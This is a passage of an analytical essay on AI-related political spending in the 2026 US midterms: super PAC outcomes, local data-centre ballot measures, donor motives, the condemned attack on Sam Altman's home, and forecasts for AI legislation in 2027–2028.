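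The safety side spent 2.6 times as much as the industry side and still lost. But Michael Bloomberg also put about $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, his former aide, and did not cite AI as a reason. If that money is included, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by only about $21 million to $18 million.

Leading the Future gained little in policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The network may have cared more about frightening other candidates, as the researcher Molly White suggested to NPR before the vote (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026). She added that one junior member of Congress would have had little effect on regulation anyway. But people can argue endlessly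 about why Bores lost, and Leicht had predicted in April that this would make the threat weak.

### Forty of 41 data-centre measures

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are better evidence of what people think about data centres than any Senate race, because people were voting on data centres rather than choosing between parties.

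They still don't represent the whole country. A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organised, and Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* counts 21 of the successful measures in Ohio. The measures also varied. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for companies seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Someone who votes for conditions on a tax break may not want the national moratorium that Bernie Sanders proposes.

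### Money in a wave year

Democrats gained nine Senate seats and at least 45 House seats, which makes it very hard to tell what any donor's money achieved. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates between them in the general election (11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both opposed, is counted twice), and all ten lost. Nine were Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing in such a year whatever anyone spent, and the races were independent, there would be a 39% chance that all nine lost. A national swing moves races together, so the true chance would be higher. The tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat. The Democratic wave can't easily explain his defeat, but one race is weak evidence that the spending worked.

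Public First is a better comparison because it supported candidates of both parties for the same reason. In the general election, the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered far more than the network's support.

Donors also choose races partly by how they expect them to go. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that the money for Graham arrived in the final weeks, as her seat looked less and less safe. A network that rescues struggling candidates will lose often even if its advertisements work, so a list of winners and losers proves little. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* takes that total from reports filed after the election, and adds that only two of the 40 candidates Musk supported with at least $100,000 won. This is not enough to conclude that his money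 defeated the other 38, although Democrats in Texas did use his donations against the candidate he backed there.

Primaries are a fairer test of the money's effect, since the candidates share a party. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat a progressive challenger after Public First spent more than $1.6 million to support her. The race was close enough that the money may well have mattered.

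AI itself may not have moved many votes either. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it decided few races beyond some local ones. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites a survey that ranked AI and data centres 19th among issues, and adds that Democrats running for governor did better if they didn't support data-centre bans. The claim about governors' races comes from the head of a technology industry group, and the candidates who supported bans may have run in harder states.

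### Alliance for a Better Future

Alliance for a Better Future is harder to classify than the four networks, because Gage counts it as an ally of the tech right but one of its advisers distrusts AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls it a conservative AI group and reports that it spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine and Iowa, all three of whom lost. It also paid for an ad in Kansas that promoted AI but warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit".

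The Kansas advertisement fits Gage's description better than the adviser's scepticism. So does the group's opposition in Michigan to Abdul El-Sayed, who had called for a ban on superintelligence. But a conservative who wanted Republicans to regulate AI could have supported the same candidates and run the same advertisement, so the spending is much better evidence of which party the group prefers than of what it wants from AI.

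### Whether interests explain it better

A simpler explanation for most of this spending is commercial self-interest. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a small group of companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to shape the rules for their own business, as oil and drug companies have done for decades. On this account, the visions mainly give donors respectable reasons for what they would want anyway. White told NPR that the fight between the two big networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. White's tracker, Citation Needed, notes that critics suspect the rules Anthropic favours would also help its business.

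Leading the Future seems to have been paying for access to politicians, who didn't always go on to agree with it. It spent $200,000 on a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act and more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new governor-elect of Florida, who later came out in favour of state AI rules. A group that cared only about its vision would have been more selective. Campaign advertisements are weaker evidence, because sincere believers might also use whatever message wins. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found one advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah, Ben McAdams, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

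Andreessen's vision and his financial interest would lead him to make the same donation, so his behaviour can't show which one motivates him. Donations are better evidence of motive when the two conflict. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. In September, Gage listed an OpenAI employee as the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, at $200,000. OpenAI employees also helped fund Dream NYC, which spent $2.5 million supporting Bores. People who pay to defeat candidates favoured by their own company's president are unlikely to be doing it for the money, particularly if they own shares in the company. Anthropic employees also gave to Dream NYC, but that is weaker evidence because their employer was on the same side.

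Musk's political spending is hard to explain by his vision for AI. He endorsed Amodei's slowdown in September but gave hundreds of millions of dollars to help the party of a president who refuses to slow down. He has many other reasons to support Republicans, so his donations are weak evidence of what he thinks of AI.

Interests probably best explain which visions have money behind them. Gage found that donors outside the industry supplied less than 2% of the total. AI ethics researchers and right populists had no super PACs of their own in these elections, although their ideas of a good outcome are as definite as Andreessen's. Visions explain more of what people do when they could have profited from keeping quiet.

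### Protest and the attack on Altman's home

Groups without much money can still protest. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for a demonstration called Stop the AI Race. One demand of such protesters, cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, is that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does too. This is hard to chant, but it follows from the halt advocates' view that no company can safely stop alone.

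Early on 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in the same city. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the danger of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. Within 48 hours police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

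PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others who work on AI safety also quickly condemned the attack. Halt advocates have to explain why the belief that a company may kill everyone doesn't justify violence against the people who run it. Trying to burn someone's home is plainly wrong, and they can add that attacking one executive wouldn't stop his company, let alone its competitors. Violence also makes it harder to win the government support and public trust that a treaty depends on.

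Many people outside the field reacted differently. Some joked about the attack on social media, and one asked where to contribute to the suspects' bail. According to Transformer, the journalist Brian Merchant traced the appeal of such attacks to resentment of unaccountable billionaires. That resentment is closer to the left populists' complaint than to a fear of superintelligence.

Transformer concludes that the safety movement should build a broader coalition, partly to give angry people something useful to do. That may be good advice, but the attack is weak evidence for it, because the suspect had already found an organisation that campaigns peacefully and it apparently didn't change his mind.

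### Whether partisan allies help the safety cause

A broader coalition would bring in people with strong party loyalties, and safety advocates disagree about whether that would help. Many worry that if Democrats adopt the cause, Republicans will come to oppose it. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the opposite is true of popular issues, because partisan attacks on an unpopular policy hurt the president and give him a reason to back down. Its main examples are Trump's tariffs and the occupation of Minneapolis, on both of which he retreated under intense criticism from the other side. It also cites the many right-wing accounts that agreed with Sanders when he opposed a brand of surveillance camera.

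Those examples may not carry over to AI. Tariffs raise prices that voters notice at once, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because Republican and Democratic voters held similar views about it in the 1990s and then moved far apart as the parties did.

But some Republicans have already reacted to the November election as the post would predict. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) urges the party to write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028. In McHugh, Sutton and colleagues' *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, a conservative at the Institute for Family Studies blames the party for siding with "Big Tech and corporate plutocrats". The loss seems to have made these Republicans more interested in regulation, though the accord sets no limit on the pace of development.

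With 56 senators, Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Ratifying a treaty would take at least 11 Republican senators. Overriding a veto would take the same number, plus at least 30 Republicans in the House, where Democrats will have 260 seats. Partisan campaigning could make AI a more prominent issue, but a bill would still need some Republican support. Public First planned for this by supporting both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost in November, leaving it with fewer allies in the party whose votes it needs.

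### Expectations for 2027 and 2028

Democrats will control hearings and subpoenas from January 2027, so investigations are much more certain than new laws. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democrats have already asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before models are released. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be illegal for a person. According to the article, bipartisan laws are most likely on children's online safety and chip exports. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Democrats will also question officials about chip sales to China.

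Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Greg Casar will have to reintroduce their superintelligence ban. The percentages below are rough judgements based on each group's aims and the votes available.

| Group | Expectation | Check on | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists and the tech right | At least 70% of what Leading the Future's network spends in support of candidates goes to Republicans, up from 56% by July 2026 | Filings after the November 2028 election | 65% |
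| Supporters of national advantage | Trump accepts no law or treaty that limits how fast American companies develop AI | 31 December 2027 | 90% |
| Frontier developers | At least one of their chief executives testifies to Congress about AI safety | 30 June 2027 | 85% |
| Halt advocates | Sanders reintroduces the ban and neither chamber passes it | 31 December 2027 | 90% |
| Right populists and social conservatives | A federal law to protect children from chatbots takes effect or awaits its start date | 31 December 2027 | 40% |
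| Left populists and unions | A House committee approves a tax on AI or data centres | 31 December 2027 | 50% |
| AI ethics researchers | Congress passes no law aimed mainly at discrimination by AI | 31 December 2027 | 90% |
| Normal-technology school and pragmatists | A federal law requires audits or incident reports from frontier developers | 31 December 2027 | 25% |
| Longtermists and successionists | Neither major party's presidential nominee campaigns on the far future or on successors to humanity | November 2028 | 95% |

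The first row is based on Hashim and Irwin's guess that Leading the Future will return with a much more partisan plan. The network says it is committed to 2028 and still has more than $20 million. If it instead endorses a law with binding audits, that would be evidence against the idea that people who fear delay simply fight rules. Leicht expects moderates in both parties to need such a law by 2028, because populists will be attacking them over AI in the presidential primaries.

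Democratic candidates will have another reason to keep their distance from AI money. Under a rule that the party's national committee presented in November, anyone who wants to take part in its official debates must promise to denounce certain advertisements by outside groups, including super PAC attacks on other Democrats in the race. Leading the Future could still run an advertisement like those it ran against Bores, but the candidate the advertisement was meant to help might have to condemn it.
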